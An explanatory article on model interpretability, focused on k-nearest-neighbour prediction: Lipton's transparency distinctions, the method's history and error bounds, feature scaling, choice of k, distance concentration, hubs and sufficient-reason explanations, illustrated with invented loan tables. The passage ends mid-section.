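# Whether the interpretability of nearest-neighbour and other simple models is lost as machine learning grows more complex

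## What it means for a model to be interpretable

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model is a rule for predicting something unknown about a case from known facts, and a computer works out the rule from past cases. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others contain billions of numbers and no one can follow the arithmetic. The difference matters most when a prediction helps decide something about a person, such as whether they get a loan or bail.

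A common view is that machine learning gave up interpretability for accuracy. *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Hazard, Fusting and colleagues, 2019) states that models became more complex in order to approximate more complex functions, and lost their interpretability as a result. The once popular k-nearest-neighbour method (k-NN), which predicts from the most similar past cases, received much less attention. Hazard and colleagues wrote as staff of Diveplane, a company with its own technology to offer, and their paper argues for bringing k-NN back. Whether their history is right depends a good deal on what "interpretable" means.

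### A loan table and six kinds of model

Suppose a lender has records of six past loans. The figures are invented.

| Applicant | Income ($ thousand a year) | Debt (% of income) | Years in job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 15 | 8 | repaid |
| B | 48 | 20 | 5 | repaid |
| C | 35 | 45 | 1 | defaulted |
| D | 55 | 50 | 2 | defaulted |
| E | 30 | 18 | 6 | repaid |
| F | 41 | 38 | 3 | defaulted |

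The six rows are the training data. Income, debt and years in job are features, and the outcome, which the lender wants to know in advance, is the label. Tabular data is data in rows and columns, where each column usually has its own meaning. A seventh person, G, applies with an income of 45, debt of 25% and four years in the job. The model's guess about G's outcome is its prediction. This task is classification because the model is guessing a category. If it were guessing a number, such as a house price, the task would be regression.

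The lender needs a model that is accurate for people outside the table. To estimate this accuracy, analysts hold some rows back, train the model on the others and calculate the share of held-back rows it gets right, called the test accuracy. Test accuracy can be far lower than accuracy on the training data. The rule "people who earn exactly 62, 48 or 30 thousand repay, and everyone else defaults" gets all six rows right but is useless for G. Such a rule overfits, meaning that it matches coincidences in the training data that will not recur.

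A k-NN model stores the table and looks up the k rows closest to the new one. With k set to three, the rows closest to G are B, F and E. Two of them repaid, so the model predicts that G will repay. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. One that fits the table is 2 + 0.02 × income − 0.1 × debt + 0.1 × years, where a score above zero means repayment. G scores 0.8. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Here a single question, whether debt exceeds 30% of income, sorts all six rows correctly. An additive model is a sum like the linear model, but with a curve in place of each weight, so debt might have little effect up to 30% and a large effect beyond it. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features.

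The other two kinds are harder to read. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier ones left. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed operation to the result. A large network has billions of weights.

Analysts commonly call both of these black boxes, meaning that the computation is too complicated to follow. There is a mathematical case for applying the label to sums of trees. For a single tree, a computer can quickly check whether certain features, say income and debt, settle a prediction whatever values the other features take. For votes among many trees, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that no efficient method for this check exists, given the standard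 assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve). Shrinking the individual trees does not help, though using only a few of them does. These results concern the worst case, and a particular set of boosted trees may be easier to check. A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) points out that nobody can interpret a model without access to it, however simple its mechanism.

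### Three senses of transparency

People who call a model interpretable may mean quite different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) provides the most widely used distinctions, separating three senses in which a model can be transparent.

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, work through every step that leads from an input to a prediction.
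- Decomposability: each part of the model, including its inputs and its weights, has a meaning that one can put into words.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning procedure itself, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a prediction from a balanced decision tree with 5,000 leaves takes about 13 questions. Each question has a plain meaning, and anyone can work through them by hand. But the whole tree contains 4,999 questions, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton allows for this by suggesting two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

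A linear model with 10,000 terms fails both subtypes, since a prediction may need 10,000 multiplications. Yet each weight can still be interpreted separately, and the training procedure is about as well understood as any in the field. Interpreting even a single weight takes care. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. And if analysts built the 10,000 features by heavily processing the raw data, the weights may have no plain meaning.

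By contrast, a person can work through a very small neural network by hand, but its intermediate numbers stand for nothing in particular. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,000 online participants to run three models by hand on invented data with two to five features. The analysis covered the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Guessing would have been right half the time. The correct output was reached by 717 people on decision trees, 592 on logistic regression (a linear model whose score becomes a probability), and 556 on a network with three hidden units. Participants then had to say what the model would predict after a small change to the input, without redoing the whole calculation. The number who were correct was almost unchanged for trees, at 719, but fell to 499 for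 the network, which is indistinguishable from guessing. So people could carry out the network's arithmetic somewhat better than chance without coming to understand its behaviour. Accuracy on the trees also fell as the number of steps rose, which fits the point about the 5,000 leaves.

More recent work replaces the human reader with a language model. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, fitted models to synthetic data, printed each fitted model as text, and had a language model answer questions from the text alone, such as what the fitted model predicts for a given input. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the tests, while TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many tables, passed 17%. The explainable boosting machine, a standard additive model, passed 49%. Singh and colleagues attribute the low scores of such models to printed descriptions that grow with the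 data. This is another case of decomposability without simulatability, since every curve is legible but there is too much to read. Singh and colleagues leave open how well the scores apply to human readers.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts sixteen methods by Lipton's scheme, placing trees under simulatability, linear and additive models under decomposability, and k-NN under algorithmic transparency. It uses the last term more loosely than Lipton does, for any model whose path from input to output can be examined. Lipton's own definition concerns the training procedure, and k-NN meets it almost trivially because basic k-NN training only stores the data. k-NN is harder to simulate, since nobody can compute the distances to a million stored rows by hand. Once the search is done, though, the prediction depends on a few stored cases that anyone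 can inspect.

Lipton concludes that a claim about interpretability means little until its author defines the term. The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts that the concept is mixed but denies that it is ill-defined. He treats interpretability as a matter of degree, which falls as a model takes more inputs, grows larger, curves more sharply in response to single features, or lets more features interact. These criteria can conflict with how easy a model is to read. A small tree may combine several features in one path, which lowers its interpretability by the last criterion, and still be easy to read because each step is a yes or a no. People also understand different kinds of model differently. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change at one point knows how it responds everywhere, whereas knowing one branch of a tree reveals nothing about the next. On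 this account, no single scale ranks all models, but it is usually clear what would make a given kind of model more or less readable.

### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

A model is inspectable, or "inherently interpretable" in the literature, if a person can read and check its own computation. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, where a separate method accounts for a black box's prediction after training, without changing the black box. One popular method fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour near a single case and presents the weights as the reasons for the prediction.

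Post hoc explanation preserves the black box's accuracy, but the explanation may be wrong. Billa and colleagues write that post hoc methods only approximate the model and may not reflect how it reached its decision, while an inspectable model's explanation states its logic exactly. Lipton adds that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations. The two kinds of explanation are not always easy to separate. Some of the models that Singh and colleagues evolved with coding agents print a simplified equation but actually use a more detailed predictor, so the equation is partly the model and partly a summary of it.

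Explanations can also differ in whether they refer to past cases or to properties of the input. A case-level explanation is that G will probably repay because B, F and E are the most similar applicants and two of them repaid. A feature-level explanation, using the linear model above, is that G's debt took 2.5 points off the score and G's income added 0.9. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes general versions of both that apply to any model. Data attribution scores the influence of each training example, and feature attribution scores the influence of each input feature. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used both styles, among others, in an experiment where 288 people decided on loan requests with an AI's help.

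Either style can come from an inspectable model or from a post hoc method. A k-NN model computes its prediction from the labels of the new case's nearest neighbours, so showing those neighbours shows what determined the prediction. Analysts can also find the training cases whose internal representations in a neural network are closest to that of the new case, and show those to the user. Lipton classes this as post hoc. The two explanations may look identical, even though the labels of the cases shown need not have determined the network's prediction.

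Similar cases are easy to understand, but they do not show how much the differences between them matter. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of valuing a house by comparison with one worth $500,000 that is 500 square feet smaller and three miles closer to the city centre. An estate agent would adjust for both differences. At $20,000 per thousand square feet and minus $5,000 per mile from the centre, the estimate becomes $495,000 (the paper prints $505,000, a sign error). These adjustment rates are feature-level information, which a list of neighbours alone does not contain.

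### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that machine learning lost its interpretability as it grew more complex can mean that simple models became harder to read. A k-NN model with three neighbours and a handful of meaningful features is as readable as it ever was, but some of the changes researchers made to improve simple models' accuracy also made them harder to read. When Billa and colleagues added terms for powers and products of features to linear models, accuracy rose and the number of terms increased sharply. Readability therefore has to be judged separately for each improved model.

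It can also be a historical claim, that other models replaced the simple ones. Hazard and colleagues give practical reasons for the decline of k-NN: the computation needed to find neighbours in large datasets, the difficulty of choosing a distance, and the method's sensitivity to noisy or irrelevant features. In their account, nobody abandoned k-NN because its predictions had become hard to explain. The replacement was also incomplete. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason.

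Researchers disagree about whether accuracy required replacing simple models with complex ones. Hazard and colleagues describe a perception, supported by some evidence, that accuracy trades off against interpretability. Among the existing methods that Singh and colleagues tested, TabPFN predicted best but was hard to read, and the most readable methods predicted much worse. Several of the models their agents evolved did not follow this pattern. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off an artefact of model design, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases an interpretable model is no less accurate. The answer may also depend on the data. Each column in a loan table means something to the lender, but the raw features of a photograph are single pixels, and a weight on one pixel explains very little.

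## How nearest-neighbour prediction works and why it was popular

The k-nearest-neighbour model relies on an everyday assumption, that things which look alike tend to turn out alike. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, give the example of forecasting a baseball player's performance from the records of similar players. Turning the idea into a procedure takes five steps:

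1. Store every past case together with its label.
2. Choose a distance, meaning a rule that turns the differences between two cases into a single number.
3. When a new case arrives, compute its distance to each stored case and rank the stored cases from nearest to farthest.
4. Keep the first k of them.
5. For classification, predict the most common label among those k cases. For regression, predict the average of their labels.

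Distance is usually measured as Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. For a categorical feature, such as type of employment, the difference can be counted as 0 when two cases match and 1 when they don't. With two classes, an odd k prevents tied votes. The share of neighbours with a given label is also a rough estimate of that label's probability, so if two of three neighbours repaid their loans, the estimated chance of repayment is about 67%.

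### How scaling changes the neighbours

The second step can decide the prediction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a 40-year-old with an income of $50,000 applies for a loan, and the lender has records of three past applicants.

| Past applicant | Age | Income ($) | Outcome | Distance on raw numbers | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 52,000 | repaid | 2,000 | 0.22 |
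| B | 65 | 50,500 | defaulted | 501 | 2.50 |
| C | 39 | 47,000 | repaid | 3,000 | 0.32 |

On the raw numbers, B is the nearest and a 1-NN model predicts default, because one dollar of income counts as much as one year of age. B is 25 years older than the new applicant, yet this adds less than 1 to a distance of 501. If we divide age by 10 and income by 10,000, ten years count as much as $10,000. A's distance becomes √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 and B's becomes √(2.5² + 0.05²) = 2.50. A is now the nearest, so rescaling alone has changed the prediction to repayment.

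If all three neighbours had equal votes, the prediction would be "repaid" on either scale. But many versions of k-NN give nearer cases more weight, and then the scale matters again. If each vote's weight is one divided by the distance, "repaid" gets 29% of the vote on the raw numbers and 95% after scaling.

In this example the case-level explanation is accurate both times. The raw model did predict default because of B. But being able to see the neighbours has a practical benefit, because a loan officer who sees a 65-year-old presented as the closest match for a 40-year-old will suspect that something is wrong with the distance measure.

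A common remedy is to divide each feature by its range in the stored data. Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, do this to give all features equal relevance when nothing else is known about them, but equal relevance is often a poor assumption. A single extreme value can also distort the scaling. If one stored applicant earned a million dollars, the income gaps between everyone else would shrink almost to nothing, and most comparisons would depend mainly on age. *Construction of a k-nearest-neighbour credit-scoring system* (1997) treats the choice of distance as an important part of the work and proposes an adjusted version of Euclidean distance.

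### Small and large k

Labels depend partly on luck. A careful borrower can fall ill and default, leaving a misleading record. With k = 1, every later applicant whose nearest case is that record gets the wrong prediction. A larger k reduces the effect of such records but also includes people less like the new applicant. If k equals the number of stored cases, every applicant gets the majority label of the whole table.

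Chen and Shah work out the conditions a good k must meet in regression, where the aim is to estimate the average label of cases like the new one. For a tolerated error ε, k must be at least proportional to 1/ε² to average out random variation in the labels, so halving the tolerated error takes four times as many neighbours. But all k neighbours must also be close enough to the new case that their true average labels are nearly the same as its own. So k can be no larger than the number of stored cases within that distance, which is roughly the size of the dataset multiplied by the probability that a random case falls there. If the dataset is too small, no k meets both conditions.

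Analysts don't know in advance how quickly the true average changes, so they usually try several values of k on held-back rows and keep the one that predicts best. They can't use the training data to choose, because with k = 1 each stored case is its own nearest neighbour, and the model scores 100% on those cases however badly it does on new ones. A larger k also makes the explanation longer, since a lender can read through three past applications but hardly 200.

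### From an Air Force report to a standard method

The timeline in *A Millennium of Nearest Neighbor Methods* (Chen, 2017) starts with the *Book of Optics* by the 11th-century scholar Alhazen. He explained visual recognition as a search through memory for a form similar to the object in view, and he allowed that there might be no form similar enough.

The statistical method dates from February 1951, when Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. They wanted to decide which of two populations an observation came from, given a sample of each. The standard tool of the time, the linear discriminant function, assumed that both populations had bell-shaped normal distributions with the same pattern of spread. Fix and Hodges warned that such a tool could give very bad results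 when its assumptions were far from true, and they looked for a procedure that assumed no particular shape.

They began by counting how many members of each sample fell in a small region around the new observation. A region that is too small holds too few points for a reliable count, while a large one includes points that have little to do with the observation. So they fixed a number k, let the region grow until it held k points from the two samples combined, and compared how many had come from each, allowing for the sizes of the samples. They proved, under mild conditions, that if k keeps growing with the samples but becomes a vanishing fraction of them, the procedure ends up making the same decisions as the best procedure available to someone who knows both populations exactly. A second report under the same title, by Fix and Hodges (1952), examined performance with small samples.

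In early 1966 a student, Peter Hart, was classifying patterns by their nearest neighbour. He asked Thomas Cover, who had just begun teaching at Stanford, whether the method had any good theoretical properties. Cover and Hart published their answer in 1967, and the method spread quickly. Wilson (1972) remarked that surveys of pattern recognition, which includes tasks such as reading handwritten characters, almost always included nearest-neighbour rules.

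In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers built related programs known as case-based reasoning systems. Such a program retrieves an old case and adapts it to the new problem, whereas k-NN only copies or averages labels. Aha and colleagues, who presented their own algorithms as a focused form of case-based learning, describe one such program in commercial use at the Niagara Mohawk Power Company in New York State. It forecast the company's power load by making a first estimate from stored cases and then adjusting it by rules. The program was as accurate as the company's experts and took two minutes, compared with their two hours. A 2008 data mining survey still listed k-NN among the field's top ten algorithms.

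### The Cover-Hart bound

Cover and Hart showed that, with two classes and unlimited data, the error rate of 1-NN is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate any rule could achieve with the same features. R is usually above zero, because two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. If R is 10%, 1-NN is wrong at most 18% of the time.

Let p be the probability that someone with exactly the same features as a new applicant repays. As the number of stored cases grows, the nearest one becomes practically identical to the new applicant. If p does not change abruptly as the features change, this neighbour also had probability p of repaying. The 1-NN prediction is wrong when the neighbour repaid and the new applicant defaults, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the total probability of error is 2p(1 − p).

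The best possible rule predicts the more likely outcome, so its chance of error for this applicant, r, is the smaller of p and 1 − p. 1-NN's chance of error for the same applicant is 2r(1 − r), or 2r − 2r². R is by definition the average of r over all applicants, and the average of r² is at least R². The overall error of 1-NN is therefore at most 2R − 2R², or 2R(1 − R).

1-NN reaches the bound only if every applicant is equally hard to predict. If half of them are perfectly predictable and the best rule gets 20% of the others wrong, R is still 0.10, but 1-NN errs 16% of the time. Using more neighbours also reduces the error. When r is 0.10 for every applicant, the error with unlimited data falls from 18% with one neighbour to about 12.2% with three and 10.7% with five.

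This is a strong guarantee for such a crude method, but R depends on the features. If they contain no information about repayment and half of all applicants repay, R is 0.5 and the guarantee holds even if 1-NN does no better than a coin toss. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, a weakness that Aha and colleagues point out. Chen and Shah present later guarantees for datasets of a given size, but these depend on quantities that are hard to estimate, such as how often a new case falls near the boundary between the classes. When there are many features, even the nearest case in a large dataset may be far away.

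### Why people liked it

People liked k-NN partly because it has no training phase. A lender can add a new case as a row in the table, and the next prediction can use it. The computer has to do more work at prediction time instead, but a lender whose records grow every day never has to refit the model.

The method also assumes little about the data beyond similar cases tending to have similar labels, so k-NN can follow patterns in the stored cases that a linear model, limited to straight-line effects, cannot represent. Chen and Shah say this lets the data "more directly drive predictions", but they add that someone must still choose the features and the distance, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible.

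Basic k-NN also lets people trace a decision to the training data that caused it, without any extra effort. Hazard and colleagues make this traceability the first aim of their own work. Tracing decisions also helps people find faults. Chen and Shah recommend looking up the neighbours of held-back cases that the model got wrong, because those neighbours often give clues to a better distance measure or set of features.

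An error found in this way is easy to correct. Suppose the lender is using raw numbers, and a check reveals that B's default was a clerical mistake. Correcting one word in the table changes the new applicant's prediction from default to repayment. Deleting B would have the same effect, since A would then be the nearest. Either correction can change predictions only for applicants who had B among their k neighbours. With a linear model, the lender would have to refit the weights, and every applicant's score might move slightly. However, if the lender uses k-NN with features scaled by their range, deleting B reduces the range of ages from 26 years to two, which changes the distances for everyone unless the lender keeps the old scale.

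Analysts can also automate the correction of stored cases. Wilson studied a nearest-neighbour rule that edits its stored samples before using them. In the version Chen and Shah describe, the computer discards any stored case whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This removes many recording errors and accidents. It can also remove people who are correctly recorded but unusual, because the rule cannot distinguish a rare kind of reliable borrower surrounded by defaulters from a recording error.

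### Why it lost ground, and what has changed since

The objections to nearest-neighbour methods were well known by the 1980s. Aha and colleagues repeat a 1984 list by the statistician Leo Breiman and three co-authors, whose own book promoted decision trees. According to the list, nearest-neighbour methods need a lot of computation because they keep every training case. Noise and irrelevant features make them less accurate, they are sensitive to the choice of similarity measure, and they have no natural way to handle categories or missing values. The last objection is that they reveal little about the structure of the data.

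That last objection counts against k-NN's interpretability. A lender can read from a small tree that debt above 30% of income is what matters across all applicants. A k-NN model can show why one applicant got a particular prediction, but it contains no general rule to read. So at least some of k-NN's early rivals appealed to people because they were easier to read in this respect, which does not fit the view that machine learning simply gave up readability for accuracy.

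Hazard and colleagues attribute the decline of nearest-neighbour prediction mostly to slower searches as datasets grew. The simplest search compares the new case with every stored one. With a million rows and 50 features, that means 50 million subtractions for a single prediction. In the 1970s the computer scientist Jon Bentley described a faster method, the k-d tree. It splits the stored cases in half at the median of one feature, then splits each half at the median of another, and so on. For a million rows, about 20 splits lead from the whole table to a single case, and the computer then checks only a few neighbouring regions. But the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the k-d tree works well only when there are few features.

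The larger gain came from accepting approximate results. Locality-sensitive hashing, which Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani introduced in 1998, assigns cases to buckets so that similar cases usually land in the same one. The computer then searches one bucket, or a few, instead of the whole table. Newer methods link each stored case to others near it and follow the links towards the new case. Hardware also improved. In *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2007), Cunningham and Delany already considered slow running much less of a problem than it had been. Chen and Shah go further and suggest that computational efficiency, once the methods' weakness, may have contributed most to the popularity of nearest-neighbour methods.

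Fast search somewhat limits what a person can read from the model, because an approximate search may miss the true nearest case. The cases it returns are still the ones whose labels produced the prediction, so the explanation remains accurate, but a lender can no longer promise that no stored applicant was more similar. Fast search also makes cases harder to delete. Chen and Shah list six properties that a search structure should ideally have, including quick deletion, and report that no known structure has all of them. The boundary tree, one of the most flexible, has all except quick deletion. A lender can mark a case as deleted and skip it until the next rebuild, but this is more trouble than removing a row from a table.

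Storing every case was difficult when computers had little memory. In 1968 Hart published a method that stores a case only if the cases already stored would misclassify it. This can shrink the table a great deal, but it is also very likely to store mislabelled cases, because the other cases tend to misclassify them. Aha and colleagues found that the accuracy of their own storage-reducing algorithm fell quickly with noisy data, and they had to add a statistical test to identify the noisy cases. Memory is no longer a problem for most tables. A million rows of 50 numbers take up about 400 megabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Keeping every case also makes the explanations better, because a reduced table may no longer contain the past applicant who most resembles the new one.

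Choosing a distance remains difficult, and the choice is closely tied to how k-NN compares in accuracy with other methods. A decision tree splits the data on the columns that best separate the labels, so it can ignore a useless column, while basic k-NN counts every column in every comparison. Even so, single trees were not clearly more accurate. Aha and colleagues reported that their noise-tolerant method compared favourably with a noise-tolerant tree algorithm, and they expected trees, rules, simple networks and stored cases to give nearly the same answers on many problems, given enough data. Large sums of trees, and later large neural networks, were the first to be clearly more accurate. Faster search alone could not close that gap, because it does not make the nearest cases more relevant to the prediction.

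Chen and Shah show that one can rewrite the prediction of a decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees) or a set of boosted trees as a weighted combination of training labels. Two cases count as close when the trees tend to sort them into the same leaves. The stronger forests and boosted trees that displaced k-NN can therefore be seen as nearest-neighbour methods that learn their distance from the labels instead of having a person choose it beforehand.

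## When the nearest cases do not explain the prediction

The neighbours behind a k-NN prediction show whose labels decided it, but not which features made those cases the nearest. A lender can work this out by comparing the rows if the table has three columns, but with 300 it is hard to see what the application and its neighbours have in common. For this reason, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, consider it too simple to call k-NN interpretable just because its neighbours can be identified. Adding columns to the table is enough to cause this problem, even if the method becomes no more complex.

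Ranking the features by how much they add to the distance is of limited help in explaining a prediction. The ranking is easy to compute, because squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature. But it describes only the gap between two cases, and the prediction also depends on all the other stored cases. Suppose a 1-NN model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, and the applicant differs from the nearest borrower mostly in age. With a different age, the applicant might be nearest to another borrower who also repaid, so the prediction would stay the same. A small change in a feature that adds almost nothing to the distance might bring the applicant nearest to a borrower who defaulted, which would change the prediction.

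### Distances that are almost equal

With many features, the nearest case may also be hardly nearer than the rest. This effect, called distance concentration, is easiest to calculate for random points in a unit cube, where each feature is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For two such points, the squared difference in one feature has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. Squared distance is the sum of these squared differences, so with d features its mean is d/6 and its variance is 7d/180. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is therefore about 1.18/√d, which shrinks as d grows.

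| Features (d) | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 84% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 166.7 | 6.2 | 4% |

Suppose a model stores 10,000 cases. With two features, the nearest is typically about 0.005 away from a new case, and the farthest is more than a hundred times as far. With 1,000 features, the nearest is about 12.1 away and the farthest about 13.8, only 14% farther.

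Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a much more general version. For a fixed number of stored cases, if the relative spread of the distances shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches one. The features don't have to be independent or have the same distribution. Beyer and colleagues also simulated a million stored points to see how quickly this happens. With one feature, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten features, that ratio was about a million times smaller, and with 20 it was only four.

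They found weak contrast in real data too. They searched a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. In 15% of searches, at least half of the collection was within three times the distance to the nearest image. Faster search does not solve this problem. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What Is the Nearest Neighbor in High Dimensional Spaces?*, treat the quality of the answer as more fundamental than speed, because finding the nearest case quickly is of little use if being nearest is not meaningful.

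The concentration of distances makes case-level explanations unstable. As *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out, every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise is likely to change which one it is. If a lender recorded an applicant's details slightly differently, the explanation might involve different past borrowers.

The prediction can stay the same even when the nearest cases change. Beyer and colleagues describe data that forms tight, well-separated clusters, with each new case falling inside one of them. The nearest cluster is then easy to identify even with many features, and if its members share a label, k-NN predicts well. Within the cluster, however, the members are all at nearly the same distance from the new case, so picking one as the nearest is close to arbitrary. Beyer and colleagues say that the search should return the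 whole cluster. A k-NN model can therefore be accurate even when the nearest case explains the prediction no better than hundreds of others would.

### Why real tables suffer less

Real features usually depend on one another. Once a lender knows an applicant's monthly salary, annual income or income tax, the other two add little. Concentration depends roughly on the number of independent ways in which the cases vary, known as the intrinsic dimension. Beyer and colleagues tested an extreme example by generating points with up to 100 features from two random numbers. As they added features, the contrast between near and far stayed about as strong as it was with one or two.

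Correlation alone does not prevent concentration. In another of their simulations, every feature was correlated with every other, but each new one also added some random variation, and contrast faded almost as quickly as with independent features. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, cite a converse that Durrant and Kabán proved in 2009: if the relative spread does not shrink to zero and there are enough stored cases, near and far remain distinguishable. A lender can check this by measuring the distances between a sample of applicants and the stored cases, which is more informative than counting features.

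*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 real datasets and found that it was often far below the number of features. One set of handwritten numerals has 216 features but an intrinsic dimension of about 8, and a set of spoken letters has 617 features but an intrinsic dimension of about 14. Some datasets remain high-dimensional even by this measure. A collection of newsgroup messages, with one feature for each of 7,827 words, had an estimated intrinsic dimension above 3,000.

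### Irrelevant features

Basic k-NN uses every column to measure distance, so columns unrelated to the label can also change which case is nearest. Suppose that only debt affects repayment, and that debt is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Past borrower A has exactly the same debt as a new applicant, while B's debt differs by half the range, so A is nearer on debt alone. If the data also includes ten columns of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, B is nearer than A about 38% of the time. With 100 such columns, this rises to about 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

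On average, each random column adds about the same amount to both squared distances, but chance makes the two totals differ, and the typical difference grows with the square root of the number of columns. Debt's contribution stays at 0.25. With 100 random columns, the typical difference is about 2.6, roughly ten times as large.

A low intrinsic dimension does not fully protect against this problem. If 50 columns record minor variants of the applicant's address, they may amount to only two or three independent dimensions, but together they can still outweigh debt. Rescaling cannot fix this if it gives every feature equal weight.

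This affects the explanation as well as the accuracy. B is the case the model used, but a reader shown B will naturally assume that it resembles the applicant in ways that matter for repayment. In the earlier example with unscaled ages and incomes, a loan officer could see at a glance that the match was poor. With 100 columns, the officer would first have to know which ones matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

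### Hubs

Some stored cases turn up as neighbours again and again. Radovanović and colleagues call them hubs, and measure the effect by counting how many other cases have a given case among their k nearest. The average count is always k, because each case has exactly k nearest neighbours, but the counts can be very unequal. Their skewness is zero if they are distributed symmetrically and rises when a few are far above the rest. In a simulation with 10,000 random points in a unit cube and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 with three features, 1.54 with 20 and 5.45 with 100.

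Hubs form near the centre of the data. A case that is close to average in every feature is somewhat closer than other cases to everything else, whatever the number of features. This hardly matters with few features, because most new cases have some other neighbour very close by. With many features, no stored case is very close, so being slightly closer than the others is enough to make a case the nearest neighbour. In the unit cube with 1,000 features, a typical new case is about 12.9 from a random stored case, 12.1 from the nearest of 10,000, and only 9.1 from the exact centre. A stored case exactly average in every feature would therefore be the nearest neighbour of practically every new case. Radovanović and colleagues prove, for normally distributed data, that the advantage of being nearer the centre eventually grows with the number of features. Real data usually has several clusters,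 and its hubs tend to lie near the centres of these clusters.

Across their 50 real datasets, the skewness of the counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values within each column separately, which keeps each feature's distribution but destroys the dependence between features. This raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49 for the numerals with 216 features, which is good evidence that dependence between features protects real tables from hubs. It also explains why, in their tests, compressing the data into fewer columns did little to remove hubs until the number of columns fell below the intrinsic dimension. Compressing the data that far can discard useful information.

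Hubs also appear among embeddings, the lists of numbers into which neural networks turn images or text. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in several collections of images. In the least affected collection, the most popular 1% of images appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other images more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images never appeared at all. Without hubs, the most popular 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and less than 1% of images would never appear. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that in systems that look up documents for a language model, a hub may appear in the results of many unrelated queries.

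In lending, a hub is a past borrower whose record is used to explain decisions about many applicants who have little in common. Each explanation is accurate on its own, and only someone who compares many of them will notice that the same borrower keeps appearing. At the other extreme, some borrowers are not among anyone's nearest neighbours, so their records do not affect predictions for applicants like those already stored.

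Hubs reduce accuracy when their labels differ from those of the cases that have them as near neighbours. Radovanović and colleagues found that the share of neighbours with mismatched labels ranged from about 1% to 80% across datasets and had almost no correlation with intrinsic dimension. It depended mainly on how often cases with different labels fell into the same cluster, while high dimension tended to concentrate the mismatches in the hubs. When they gave less weight to the votes of cases that were often misleading neighbours, k-NN became more accurate in tests on six datasets. With this weighting, a list of the neighbours no longer fully explains a prediction, because the reader also needs to know how much each vote counted and why.

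### Explaining a neighbour's vote through features

Barceló and colleagues study two kinds of feature-level explanation that are exactly true of a k-NN model, for predictions with two possible labels. A sufficient reason is a set of the new case's features whose values guarantee its predicted label, whatever the values of the other features. A counterfactual is a case that gets the other label, and the aim is usually to find the one closest to the new case.

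Their smallest example has three features, each 0 or 1. All eight possible cases are in the training data, so a 1-NN model returns each case's stored label. The positive cases are 011, 101 and 111, and the other five are negative. The case to explain is 000, which is negative.

The third feature alone is a sufficient reason, since all the cases with a 0 in third place (000, 010, 100 and 110) are negative. The first two features together are another, since 000 and 001 are both negative. Neither of these two features is sufficient alone, because fixing only the first at 0 allows 011 and fixing only the second at 0 allows 101, both of which are positive.

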